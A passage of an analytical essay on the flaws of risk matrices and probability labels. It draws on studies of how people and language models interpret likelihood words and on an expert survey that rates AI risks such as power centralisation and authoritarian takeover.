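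This is a fair description of good practice, but many organisations attach instructions to the colours. According to JPT, red generally means "unacceptable, mitigation required", and most companies have a policy of reducing every risk in the red area. A manager who follows such a policy makes part of the spending decision before anyone compares costs. Talbot's defence works much better where people use the matrix to start a discussion than where its colours trigger action.

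### What better design can fix

Several of these faults come from careless construction, and a designer can remove them. Colouring a matrix according to Cox's conditions prevents reversals between red and green. Primatech, a process-safety firm, advises practitioners to start with the risk model behind the matrix, such as likelihood times severity, and then map the levels to ratings carefully. Vatanpour and colleagues describe such a scheme for drinking water in Alberta, Canada. It gives frequency and consequence numerical scores and uses their product to place each risk on the matrix. They think this probably prevents rankings that are worse than random, as long as the scores are valid.

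Logarithmic axes, on which each level is a fixed multiple of the one below, help more. The UK's likelihood bands, for example, go up by a factor of five. Because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, risks of equal size lie on straight diagonal lines, and a designer can give all the cells on a diagonal the same priority. Adding the level numbers also becomes meaningful, since each extra level on either scale multiplies the risk by about the same amount.

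This doesn't prevent every reversal, but it limits how large one can be. If both scales use such fivefold steps, each cell covers a 25-fold range of sizes, and the ranges of neighbouring diagonals overlap. A risk can be at most five times as large as one that ranks a single step above it, and never larger than one that ranks two or more steps above. Cox's two-by-two example has no such limit, because a "medium" risk can be as close to zero as you like.

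The limit holds only if every category has a lower and an upper bound. The UK's lowest likelihood band runs down to zero and its highest impact level has no upper bound, so the limit fails for rare catastrophes, which fall in both. A designer could add levels at both ends, but someone would then have to judge whether a takeover had a 0.1% or a 0.01% chance. Vatanpour and colleagues report that E. S. Levine, who proposed logarithmic axes as a remedy for range compression, still concluded that matrices are often uninformative when severity and likelihood are negatively correlated.

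Taggart and Wilke's design addresses a different fault, which comes from sorting outcomes into separate severity boxes. In their example, a matrix has boxes for moderate, severe and extreme weather, and a warning requires at least a 10% chance in one of them. One forecast gives a 9% chance for each box, while another gives 11% for moderate weather and 0% for the other two. Only the second forecast leads to a warning, a yellow one, even though the first implies a 27% chance of at least moderate weather, including an 18% chance of severe or extreme weather.

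They fix this by nesting the categories, so "moderate" becomes "moderate or worse". The forecaster gives a likelihood for each severity, each likelihood sets a warning level, and the public gets the highest one. For heavy rain in Sydney, the forecaster estimates the chance of more than 100, 150 and 200 millimetres in a day. The thresholds are explicit, so two forecasters with the same beliefs will issue the same warning, and greater danger can never lead to a milder warning.

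The same layout would suit the takeover entry. A rater would record one likelihood for the fall of at least one major democracy, another for a dictatorship over much of the world and a third for a permanent one, so the entry's severity and likelihood could no longer come from different scenarios. Taggart and Wilke also provide scoring rules that reward forecasters for accurate probabilities. Those rules require observed outcomes, which a weather bureau gets every day but a register of civilisation-scale risks may never get for its worst category.

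Ties remain whatever colours or axes a matrix uses. A five-by-five matrix has 25 cells and usually only three to five colours, so a register with sixty entries will always have many that a reader can't separate. The simplest remedy is to print the estimated probability and loss next to the colour. But a team with estimates good enough to place its risks reliably could sort the list by expected loss and keep the grid for display. Thomas and colleagues recommend replacing matrices with decision analysis, which directly compares the possible choices and their uncertain results. Bratvold presented the study at a petroleum engineering conference in 2013. According to Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix*, practitioners replied that matrices were still good for communication, and he answered that they lead people to have the wrong conversation.

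## Experiments on how people read and assign ratings

Practitioners told Bratvold that risk matrices are good for communication. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised experiments that tested this claim with about 2,700 people at Cambridge University's Winton Centre.

### Reading a matrix

The first experiment had 1,426 participants, who matched the UK population by age and sex. Each saw hypothetical flood risks in one of four formats: a standard matrix with rectangular cells, a matrix with square cells, a matrix whose cells grow towards the high-risk corner, or a short paragraph. The likelihood bands came from the UK's national register, so each level was five times the one below. Participants answered eight simple questions, such as which of two risks was more likely, and 18 harder ones, such as which risk's likelihood a council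 had reduced the most.

On average, people answered 6.5 to 6.8 of the eight simple questions correctly, but only 7.2 to 7.8 of the 18 harder ones. Only the matrix with growing cells led to significantly higher scores than plain text on the harder questions, by about half a question.

One likely reason for the low scores is that levels numbered 1 to 5 look evenly spaced. A reader may assume that level 4 is twice as likely as level 2, when on the UK's scale it is about 25 times as likely. Specialists make similar mistakes. Sutherland and colleagues cite a survey of professional ecologists in which 93% correctly interpreted graphs with ordinary axes, but only 56% correctly interpreted graphs with logarithmic axes, where each step multiplies the value by the same amount.

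The second experiment, with 1,273 new participants, therefore varied the labels. Everyone learned that each level was five times the previous one. Some people saw levels numbered 1 to 5, while others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The researchers also varied whether the explanation of the levels was in a separate key or built into the matrix or text. These are the average scores out of 18 on the harder questions:

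| Labels | Explanation of levels | Standard matrix | Growing cells | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Separate key | 7.60 | 7.40 | 7.23 |
| 1 to 5 | Built in | 7.84 | 8.36 | 7.09 |
| 1 to 625 | Separate key | 10.32 | 10.10 | 10.91 |
| 1 to 625 | Built in | 10.86 | 11.05 | 9.19 |

The new labels raised the average from 7.6 to 10.4, a gain of about 0.7 standard deviations. Some questions asked how many times more likely one risk was than another, which people could read directly from the new labels. A substantial gain remained when the researchers excluded those questions.

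The best design combined the new labels, growing cells and a built-in explanation. *Can you use risk matrices to make rational decisions?*, a leaflet by Sutherland and Protopopescu, compares this design's score of 11 out of 18 with 7 for an ordinary matrix, and notes that the UK's 2020 register used the redesigned shape. But the shape contributed little, since an ordinary matrix with the new labels and a built-in explanation scored 10.86, only 0.19 below the redesigned one. Plain text with the new labels and a separate key scored 10.91, so most of the benefit came from the numbers and hardly any from the grid.

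These participants saw only one or two risks, and a grid might help more when it shows many at once. The results may also not apply to professionals. In the first experiment, format made no detectable difference to people who had used matrices before, though there were few of them.

The new labels are also no more reliable than the scale behind them. The Longterm Wiki has set no ratio between "medium" and "high", so printing 5 and 25 next to them would mean inventing one. Sutherland and colleagues accept that such numbers could make an imprecise assessment look precise, but they think vague words are the greater danger.

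Proto, Recchia, Dryhurst and Freeman (2023) ran two further randomised studies, on colour. They asked people to choose between ways of reducing a risk, or to say how much they would pay for each, and found signs that people prefer a reduction that moves the risk into a cell of another colour, even when it isn't the better choice. Sutherland and Protopopescu add in their leaflet that highly numerate people were the most likely to do this, and recommend avoiding colour when the aim is to inform rather than persuade. Proto and colleagues are more cautious than the leaflet. In their paper's conclusion, quoted in the blog post *Color and Risk Evaluation*, they call the evidence preliminary and say the effect did not appear consistently across levels of impact.

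If the effect is real, it could distort decisions about the takeover entry, which is yellow in Cox's three-by-three matrix. If each scale is divided into equal thirds, cutting the entry's likelihood from 65% to 35% would leave it yellow. Cutting the likelihood from 35% to 30% would turn the entry green, although that removes only a sixth as much risk.

### What readers take "likely" to mean

Official definitions of "likely" differ. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, it means 66–90% to the European Food Safety Authority, 66–100% to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and 60–90% to NATO. Readers seldom look up these definitions, and their own interpretations of the word vary much more.

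Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty*, gave 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report and asked what probabilities the IPCC meant to convey. One group got no guidance, another could open the IPCC's table of definitions, and two others saw a numerical range next to each probability term.

When the sentences contained no numbers, 53% of people's best estimates fell outside the IPCC's official range. A quarter of the participants thought "very likely" meant less than 70%, whereas the IPCC uses it to mean more than 90%. The median reading was 33% for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely". Adding numbers to the sentences lowered those medians to 24% and 17%, and reduced the share of estimates outside the official range to 41%.

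Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) ran a similar study in 24 countries and 17 languages, published as *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*. They also found that people everywhere read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Fordham University, where Budescu works, reports that more than 11,000 people took part and that most put "very likely" at around 70%. Adding numbers to the terms doubled the rate of correct readings for the most extreme ones.

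A table defining probability words helps readers much less than putting the numbers in the sentence, mainly because people don't look at the table. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 924 people, about half of them from Australia, to one of four ways of presenting the US intelligence agencies' definitions. Participants read statements from intelligence reports and gave a lowest, best and highest estimate for each. The researchers measured how much each person's range overlapped with the official one. For example, if a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 points they cover together, an overlap of 53%.

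| Presentation | Average overlap | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| No definitions | 32% | 59% |
| Table behind a link | 39% | 64% |
| Definition appears under the mouse pointer | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets after the word | 66% | 82% |

Only 47% of the people with a link to the table clicked on it, and those who did consulted it for about two of the eight statements. Even among those who clicked, the average overlap was only 44%.

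Bracketed numbers worked better in this study than in the 2009 study, where 41% of estimates were still outside the official range. Wintle and colleagues suspect that the IPCC's definitions are part of the reason. "Likely" is anything above 66% and "very likely" anything above 90%, so the two ranges overlap, unlike the US ones. The studies also used different people and topics, so the comparison is only suggestive.

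The takeover article gives no probability range for its likelihood rating, so its readers are like Wintle and colleagues' control group, except that there is no official definition to compare their interpretations with.

Readers also notice how wide a printed range is. In the 2009 experiment, Budescu and colleagues gave one group the IPCC's full ranges and another group narrower ones. For "very likely", the ranges people gave in response averaged 23 points wide in the first group and 11 in the second. A rater with thin evidence can therefore print a wide range to show that uncertainty, which readers can't learn from the word "medium" alone.

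A vague description of an event may also change how people read the probability word attached to it. Budescu and colleagues found that people gave "likely" a higher probability in a sentence about "the most extreme" hot and cold nights than in one about a sea-level rise of 4 metres. Vagueness may not be the cause, because the sentences differ in other ways, including how serious the outcome is. Even so, the researchers' advice that authors define an event before attaching a probability to it is reasonable.

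### Raters who see the same case

Much of the evidence on how people assign ratings is observational. The international standard on risk assessment techniques, quoted by Vatanpour and colleagues, lists "significant variation between raters" among the limitations of risk matrices, but this warning comes from practice, not experiments.

In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment*, Pinto, Labaki and Miani (2026) surveyed 50 security and IT professionals, who all read the same descriptions. They rated a fictional supplier from 0 (low risk) to 10 (high risk) on 18 aspects of its computer security. The average rating was 3.6, with a standard deviation of 2.44, so two professionals chosen at random would typically differ by more than two points.

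Scores that vary this much can easily put the same case in three categories. The professionals disagreed most about how the supplier handled known software vulnerabilities, where their scores averaged 4.5 with a standard deviation of 2.74. If a company treated scores up to 3 as low, 4 to 6 as medium and 7 or more as high, and the scores followed a bell curve, about 36% of the professionals would rate this item low, 41% medium and 23% high.

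Experience made little difference to the amount of disagreement. Senior staff and specialists gave higher ratings on average than everyone else (3.87 against 3.12), but the standard deviation was 2.41 in both groups. Both groups were rating ordinary security practices in a field with established standards, where one would expect more agreement than on the chance of a worldwide dictatorship.

It is less clear whether raters drift towards the middle of a scale. Readers in the climate studies interpreted extreme terms as closer to 50% than intended, but they were guessing what someone else meant, not choosing a category for a risk. Readers also don't do this with every term. Wintle and colleagues found the effect for the most extreme terms, but their participants put plain "likely" at 73–75%, towards the upper end of the official 55–80%.

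Averages can also give a false impression of drift toward the middle. If half of a group rates a risk 1 and the other half rates it 8, the average is 4.5 even though nobody chose a middle score. The professionals' 18 average ratings in Pinto and colleagues' survey all fall between 2.9 and 5.5, but this could reflect disagreement rather than a preference for the middle. To detect drift, researchers would need individual ratings of cases whose correct ratings they already knew. A habit of choosing the middle remains a plausible explanation for the wiki's fifteen "medium" ratings out of sixteen, but these studies don't confirm it.

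Severity can also affect the probability people take a likelihood word to mean, although a register puts severity and likelihood in separate columns. Budescu and colleagues cite Patt and Schrag (2003), who found that people's interpretation of probability words varies with the severity of the event, and that those who use the words and those who read them interpret them differently. Because of this possible effect of severity, *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a review that includes 24 studies of what such words mean to people, keeps results for mild and severe outcomes separate. If severity has the same effect in registers, readers may take "medium" next to "catastrophic" to mean a different probability from "medium" next to "minor", even when the rater meant the same thing by both.

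People may also give severity slightly more weight than likelihood when they decide what to do. In their first experiment, Sutherland and colleagues asked participants whether a council should reduce a flood risk by one level of likelihood or one level of impact, at the same cost. Their answers work out at about 55% for impact and 45% for likelihood, and the format of the matrix didn't change this preference.

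### When language models assign the ratings

Language models write the Longterm Wiki's pages, so how they rate risks matters too. Pinto and colleagues gave the same 18 items to five models, including ChatGPT 5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and averaged five runs of each. The models' average rating was 1.94, 1.66 points below the professionals' average, but their ratings broadly matched the professionals' on which items were riskier, with a correlation of 0.81.

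Pinto and colleagues conclude that the models underestimate risk. That goes further than their data, because the supplier was fictional and nobody knows the right ratings. The professionals may have been too harsh. The gap between the two groups is also smaller than one standard deviation of the professionals' ratings, so a person who scored like the average model would have seemed fairly lenient among the professionals.

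The scores also depended on the model. On the handling of software vulnerabilities, ChatGPT 5 gave an average score of 4.6 and Llama 4 Scout gave 1.8. Rounded to whole numbers, these are "medium" and "low" on the scale above.

Models don't always rate more leniently than people do. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), four models graded how safely chatbots responded to people who might be suicidal. When one of them, GPT-4o, disagreed with clinicians, it most often assigned a high potential for harm to a response that the clinicians rated as best practice. The editor of a risk register therefore can't correct for model leniency by raising every model rating one level.

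The same research shows why repeating a rating is a poor check on it. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, each model's ratings scored 0.92 to 0.98 across five runs, but agreement between the four models was only 0.78. If the wiki's agent rated the takeover entry "medium" five times in a row, that would mostly show the agent's consistency. A rating from a different model would be more informative, though models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes.

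Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 language models, ranging from small open ones to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to give each of 11 probability expressions a number from 0 to 100, ten times each, and compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of people. The models put the expressions in the same order as people do, but generally gave somewhat higher numbers. The biggest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51% among the models and 37% among people.

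The models did better than people on one test of coherence. If "likely" and "unlikely" are exact opposites, their probabilities should add up to 100%. The totals were about 96% for the models and 85% for people. In another test, Petridis and colleagues asked each model to describe a number in words, then separately asked it to convert those words back into a number. The most advanced models usually gave a number close to the original, while a few of the others did no better than chance.

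When the models had to explain their answers, each model's answers became more consistent with one another, but the differences between models grew. The wiki's table requires evidence next to each rating, which may make its agent's ratings steadier without bringing them closer to another model's.

Petridis and colleagues cite experiments by Steyvers and colleagues in which longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers, whether or not the answers were right. The wiki's quality formula gives extra points for length, which may also lead readers to trust a page too much.

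### From floods to takeovers

These experiments used floods, climate findings, intelligence reports, computer security and conversations with chatbots, but no structural AI risks. In the experiments on reading, the matrix or the official definition supplied the right answers. With the takeover entry, researchers could test whether readers recover the probability the rater had in mind, but not whether that probability is correct.

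None of the studies by Budescu, Wintle, Petridis and their colleagues tested the word "medium". It is probably harder to interpret than "likely", which at least suggests a chance above 50%, because the meaning of "medium" depends on where the scale starts and ends.

Rating a structural risk also requires judging whether the event has happened at all, which these reading tasks left out. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) provides some evidence on this kind of judgment, from models that grade medical answers for risk. Agreement between the graders (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.53 to 0.71 for categories with explicit wording to look for, such as a dosage, but 0.31 for overconfident claims, which call for clinical judgment. The graders disagreed mainly about how confident a claim had to be to count as overconfident, and less about how serious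 it was once they agreed that it did.

Deciding whether something counts as an "authoritarian takeover" takes judgment, so it is much more like spotting an overconfident claim than checking a dosage. Raters would probably agree more often if they looked for a sign that anyone can check, such as a cancelled national election, but they would then miss a ruler who holds every election on time and uses AI to make sure of winning.

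## Expert surveys that ask for probabilities

Researchers can avoid part of the trouble with words like "medium" by asking experts for percentages. Saeri, Graham and colleagues at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland did this for 24 AI risks in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries. They ran a Delphi study, a survey in rounds in which experts see the group's answers and may revise their own.

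### How the experts gave their answers

Experts rated only the risks in their own fields, so each result is based on answers from 34 to 163 people. For each risk, MIT FutureTech asked them to spread 100 points across five levels of harm according to how likely each level was over the next five years. An expert who expected moderate damage but feared much worse could put 70 points on "substantial", 20 on "severe" and 10 on "catastrophic".

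They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The first round took place in September 2025. In October and November the experts saw charts of the group's answers and anonymous comments, and could change their own answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

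The levels cover ten kinds of harm. Three of them are enough to show how the scale works:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most |
| 2. Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
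| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, the experts had to use the highest level that any of them reached.

On this scale, an authoritarian takeover is "severe" (4). It becomes "catastrophic" (5) if democracy collapses worldwide or the regime becomes locked in. The Longterm Wiki's entry "AI-Enabled Authoritarian Takeover" would therefore score 4 on its title alone, and would have to describe a global or permanent regime to score 5.

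### What the experts expected

Under business as usual, the experts' average chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. These are the five risks with the highest average severity:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe | 95% interval | Chance with mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
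| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" means AI systems become able to do things like deceive people or help design weapons. The structural risks in the table are competitive dynamics, in which racing companies or states release unsafe systems to get ahead, and power centralisation, in which power and resources become concentrated among those who control the best AI.

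The experts estimated that mitigation would cut the chance of catastrophe by more than half for competitive dynamics, but by only about two fifths for power centralisation. Their comments suggest why. One expert thought developers could ease competition among themselves cheaply, for example by forming a jointly owned insurance company and policing one another through it, but was less sure about rivalry between countries. Another called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the companies that build AI are also the best placed to capture its benefits.

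I wouldn't put much weight on the exact size of these reductions.

The researchers deliberately kept the description of the mitigation scenario short, so different experts may have imagined different policies. One participant noticed that people's answers shifted by about five points and wondered how much of that came from a habit of subtracting round numbers. Saeri and colleagues add that the riskiest items had the most room to fall, so they can't tell from their data whether experts actually believed those risks were easier to reduce.

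The categories also overlap. In Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, the study's co-author Peter Slattery describes competitive dynamics as "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". If a company rushes out a model and criminals use it to bring down a power grid, the disaster could count under competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, and dangerous capabilities.

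### One average, very different risks

The average severity in the table is a summary score. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, an online chart of the results, explains the calculation with an invented risk, the first one below. The second has the same average:

| Level | First risk | Second risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | 20% | 0% |
| 2. Minor | 30% | 45% |
| 3. Substantial | 30% | 55% |
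| 4. Severe | 15% | 0% |
| 5. Catastrophic | 5% | 0% |
| Average | 2.55 | 2.55 |

The first risk has a 5% chance of catastrophe, and the second has none. If harm is measured in deaths, that 5% chance alone means at least 50,000 expected deaths (5% of a million), while the second risk can't exceed about 54 (55% of 99). The two risks have the same average because averaging counts each level as one step, a fault shared by the multiplied scores in a risk matrix.

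The chart's other axis gives the chance of substantial or worse harm, which is 50% for the first risk and 55% for the second. The second risk would therefore appear directly above the first and look slightly more urgent.

"Expected severity" also differs from the severity column in a register, because it includes the futures in which the scenario doesn't happen. For example, a risk with a 20% chance of permanent worldwide dictatorship and an 80% chance of no harm would have catastrophic severity in a register, and medium likelihood on the wiki's sample scale. Its expected severity would be (0.2 × 5) + (0.8 × 1) = 1.8, which is below "minor".

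The real results show a milder version of the problem. Three risks share an average of 3.49, but their chances of catastrophe range from 16.6% to 21.5%. False information averages only 0.05 points lower, with a 12.8% chance of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues publish the chance of catastrophe next to the average, so readers can see the difference.

Averaging across experts also hides how much they disagreed. The 95% interval for power centralisation, 12 to 25%, describes uncertainty about the group's average, and individual answers varied far more. About 80 people claimed expertise in this risk, and for a group of roughly that size, the interval implies a standard deviation of 25 to 30 points among the answers. Because the average was only 18%, the answers must have been very lopsided. For example, if one expert in five said 75% and the rest said 4%, the average and spread would be about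 right, yet most of the panel would be well below 10%.

That split is invented, but Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, and that power centralisation was among the more disputed risks. The 18% figure is the experts' average estimate, and possibly very few of them gave an estimate close to it.

### What other scales would call 10%

A 10% chance over five years falls in the UK register's 5–25% band, which is level 4 of 5. Staffordshire's planners call that level "high", while intelligence analysts call it "highly unlikely". The same chance is below medium on the Longterm Wiki's sample scale, where medium means 15–35%.

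The rating depends on the period as much as on the scale. If British officials treated the risk as malicious, they would assess its likelihood over only two years. At a steady rate, a 10% chance over five years is about 4% over two, so the risk would drop to level 3, or "medium". Over the twenty-five years to 2050, the last date in the wiki's takeover entry, the same rate gives 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%, which is above the wiki's "medium".

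The UK bands would also hide most of what the survey found. The average chance of catastrophe was at least 5% for all 24 risks even with mitigation, and no higher than about 22% without it, so all 24 would be at level 4 in both scenarios. An official who saw only the levels would conclude that the risks were equally likely and that mitigation had no effect. The wiki's scale does slightly better, since four of the five risks in the results table would be medium under business as usual and all five would be below medium with mitigation.

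### What counted as a catastrophe

The experts' 18% for power centralisation falls within the wiki's "medium", but it doesn't support the takeover entry's rating because it also covers catastrophic outcomes other than a takeover. The experts could call an outcome catastrophic if it crossed the top threshold for any of the ten kinds of harm, including a financial loss of $100 billion. An expert who gave lock-in a 2% chance, and a loss of that size without lock-in a 16% chance, would have given "catastrophic" 18%.

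Some comments suggest that the experts were thinking about money. One expert on power centralisation pointed out that the ten largest companies' share of the S&P 500 had reached 38%. Another worried that big AI firms would drive out start-ups, and estimated the losses at between $100 million and $10 billion.

A hundred billion dollars is a low bar for a worldwide catastrophe. One participant pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year lost their jobs for one year, the loss would count as "catastrophic" even if society was flourishing. The researchers first set the threshold at $10 billion, then raised it because some risks already caused more damage than that every year. This left a gap in the scale, and the same participant asked where to put a loss between $10 billion and $100 billion.

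Even the higher threshold didn't settle the matter. Several comments treat it as $20 billion a year, and one says AI-enabled scams have already passed that. Anyone who believes this should put nearly all their points on "catastrophic". For such risks, the average combines answers from people who think the catastrophe is under way and people who think it is remote, even though the two groups may agree about the facts.

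By contrast, Saeri and colleagues concede that the political threshold, authoritarian lock-in, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. The single "catastrophic" level therefore covers both a year of economic hardship for software engineers and the permanent loss of political freedom.

It is also unclear how much of the harm AI has to cause. In a comment on Slattery's *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), a forum post announcing the study, Vasco Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk. If they would hardly change, he suggested, AI may have become associated with dangers that already existed. A member of the panel raised a similar difficulty with a medical example. Some formulas overestimate kidney function in certain groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants and may die waiting. How much harm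 the formulas cause depends on the alternative, which could be an expensive blood test that the same patients might never have received.

This objection is serious for power centralisation because wealth and political power were already concentrating in many countries before modern AI, and the survey has no estimate of what would happen without it.

### Who answered

Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people from a database and through colleagues' nominations, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. Others responded to targeted outreach or volunteered through a public form. The researchers acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risks may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists may be especially worried about their own subject. About 79% of the panel came from North America or Europe, and only nine people worked at a leading AI company.

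The researchers also asked all the experts to choose, from the full list, up to three risks that concerned them most. Overreliance on AI came eighth in this vote but twentieth in the severity ratings by people who knew the subject. These specialists seem to have been less worried about overreliance than the other experts, so specialism doesn't always push ratings up. Power centralisation ranked high on both measures, and 23.5% of all experts chose it, the second-highest share.

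### Forecasters' much lower numbers

Saeri and colleagues compare their results with those of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events. Both groups estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030. The superforecasters' estimate was 0.01% and the experts' was 0.35%, 35 times as high.

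Both numbers are far below the Delphi panel's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, but the tournament's threshold was about 800 million deaths. Larger disasters are less likely, so the two sets of experts could both be right if an 800-fold increase in deaths makes a disaster about 60 times less likely. For the superforecasters to be right too, it would have to be more than 2,000 times less likely. That is still possible, because the Delphi panel could also count financial and political catastrophes that killed nobody.

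Saeri and colleagues report that their results agree with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude. This is a weak test, because a factor of ten either side of 20% allows anything from 2% to 100%. The platform question they cite also uses a different threshold of 1,000 deaths or a $200 billion loss.

### Two years or ten

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) draws on a survey of leaders and experts about 33 global risks. It ranks "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" eighth among current risks, chosen by 4% of respondents. For longer periods, the survey ranks risks by severity. AI comes 30th over two years and fifth over ten, according to Arab News' *Geoeconomic confrontation tops global risks in 2026* (2026). The World Economic Forum notes that this is the largest rise of any risk on the list.

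These are ranks rather than probabilities, so a risk can rise simply because respondents worry less about the others. The survey also lists misinformation separately from AI, in second place over a two-year horizon, although Arab News links that ranking to the rapid adoption of AI. The AI entry alone therefore understates how much AI worries respondents in the short term.

The jump from 30th to fifth is still a good reason to distrust any rating without a time horizon. This survey offers little support for the takeover entry as a warning about the next two years, but a good deal for it as a warning about the next ten.

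### Whether anyone has a track record

Between rounds, the Delphi experts saw only what other experts thought. This feedback can correct a misread definition, but it can't show whether a 10% estimate should have been 1%. Even if their answers had converged, the agreement wouldn't have made them more accurate.

Some feedback will arrive in September 2030, when the five years are up. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) passes on the researchers' warning not to combine the 24 probabilities into one overall figure, because the categories overlap. That is right for the chance of at least one catastrophe. The expected number of risks that turn catastrophic, however, is a simple sum, however much they overlap:

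(18 × 10%) + (6 × 5%) = 2.1

If the panel's averages are right and the world continues with business as usual, we should expect at least two of the 24 risks to have caused a catastrophe by then. If none had, that would be only moderate evidence against the panel, because a single event could trigger several of the risks at once, and without that event none of those risks would cause a catastrophe. People would also have to agree on whether a catastrophe had happened, which is doubtful because some experts think AI scams have already crossed the threshold.

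Forecasts of AI progress are much easier to check. Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of them in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Todd, who had expected faster progress than most, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026, but models had reached 94% by September.

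This weakens one reason for preferring the superforecasters' low estimates of catastrophe, which is that they are better at forecasting in general. It doesn't show that their estimates of harm are too low, because those also depend on how likely a catastrophe is once AI has a dangerous ability. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that AI will gain such an ability by 2030, and a 1% chance that a catastrophe follows if it does. The overall estimate is 0.1%. If AI then gains the ability early, the estimate should rise to 1%, which is still far below the Delphi panel's figures.

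Todd's review tests forecasts of the first kind. The second number depends on who gets access to the ability, how good the defences are and how governments react. A forecaster who was badly wrong about mathematics scores could still be right about these, or wrong in either direction. For power centralisation, the second number depends mostly on what courts, voters and rival companies do once AI is powerful enough to threaten them, which FrontierMath scores don't help predict.

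## Choosing what to do with coarse ratings and with fuller assessments

A rough rating is good enough for a decision if a better one wouldn't change it. Take an invented disaster that would cost 1,000 units and has a probability of p. A programme that cuts the probability by a tenth prevents an average loss of 0.1 × p × 1,000, or 100p. If a register rates the disaster "medium" and defines that as 15–35%, the programme is worth between 15 and 35 units. Whether it is worth doing depends on what it costs:

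| Cost of the programme | Break-even probability | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | Yes, anywhere in the band |
| 25 | 25% | Only in the upper half of the band |
| 40 | 40% | No, nowhere in the band |

If the programme costs 10 or 40 units, a more precise estimate than the label wouldn't change the decision. At a cost of 25, the decision depends on where in the band the probability falls. If every probability in the band is equally likely, the programme's benefit exceeds its cost half the time, by an average of five units in those cases, so learning the true probability is worth up to 2.5 units. A study that costs more than that isn't worth doing for this decision alone.

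The label passes the test only if it comes with a range. On the UK's five-level scale, "medium" means 1–5%, so the programme would be worth at most 5 units and even the cheapest version would lose money. A "medium" without a range, like the one in the takeover entry's data record, does not rule out any of the three rows.

### What the label leaves out

The calculation also assumed that the programme cuts the probability by a tenth. If the programme cuts it by only a fiftieth, it is worth 3 to 7 units, which is less than every cost in the table. These two estimates of the programme's effect differ by a factor of five, while the whole "medium" band spans a factor of only 2.3. A team with a spare week might therefore learn more by studying the programme than by refining the rating.

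If nobody could undo a takeover, waiting for better evidence is dangerous, but some safeguards are also hard to undo. *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin's report for the research group Center on Long-Term Risk, describes a scenario in which an alliance of democracies sets up temporary mass surveillance to catch terrorists armed with AI-designed weapons. The surveillance becomes permanent and the democracies slide towards totalitarianism. A register with separate rows for terrorism and takeover might list surveillance as a control on terrorism without showing that it makes takeover more likely.

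Entries that share a cause create a different problem. Suppose three entries each have a 25% chance of a 1,000-unit loss, and a programme costing 40 units would weaken their common cause enough to cut each chance by a tenth, to 22.5%. This reduces the expected loss for each entry by 25 units, so the programme is not worth its cost when judged on one entry alone. If the three losses are separate, the total reduction is 75 units and the programme is worthwhile. If the entries describe the same loss under different names, the reduction is still only 25 units. A register therefore needs to record both the shared cause and whether the losses overlap.

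AI companies have made little progress on adding up risks, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, the 2026 review from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. Their safety frameworks mostly judge each risk separately. The review lists as an open question whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole AI system unacceptable.

### Probabilistic risk assessment

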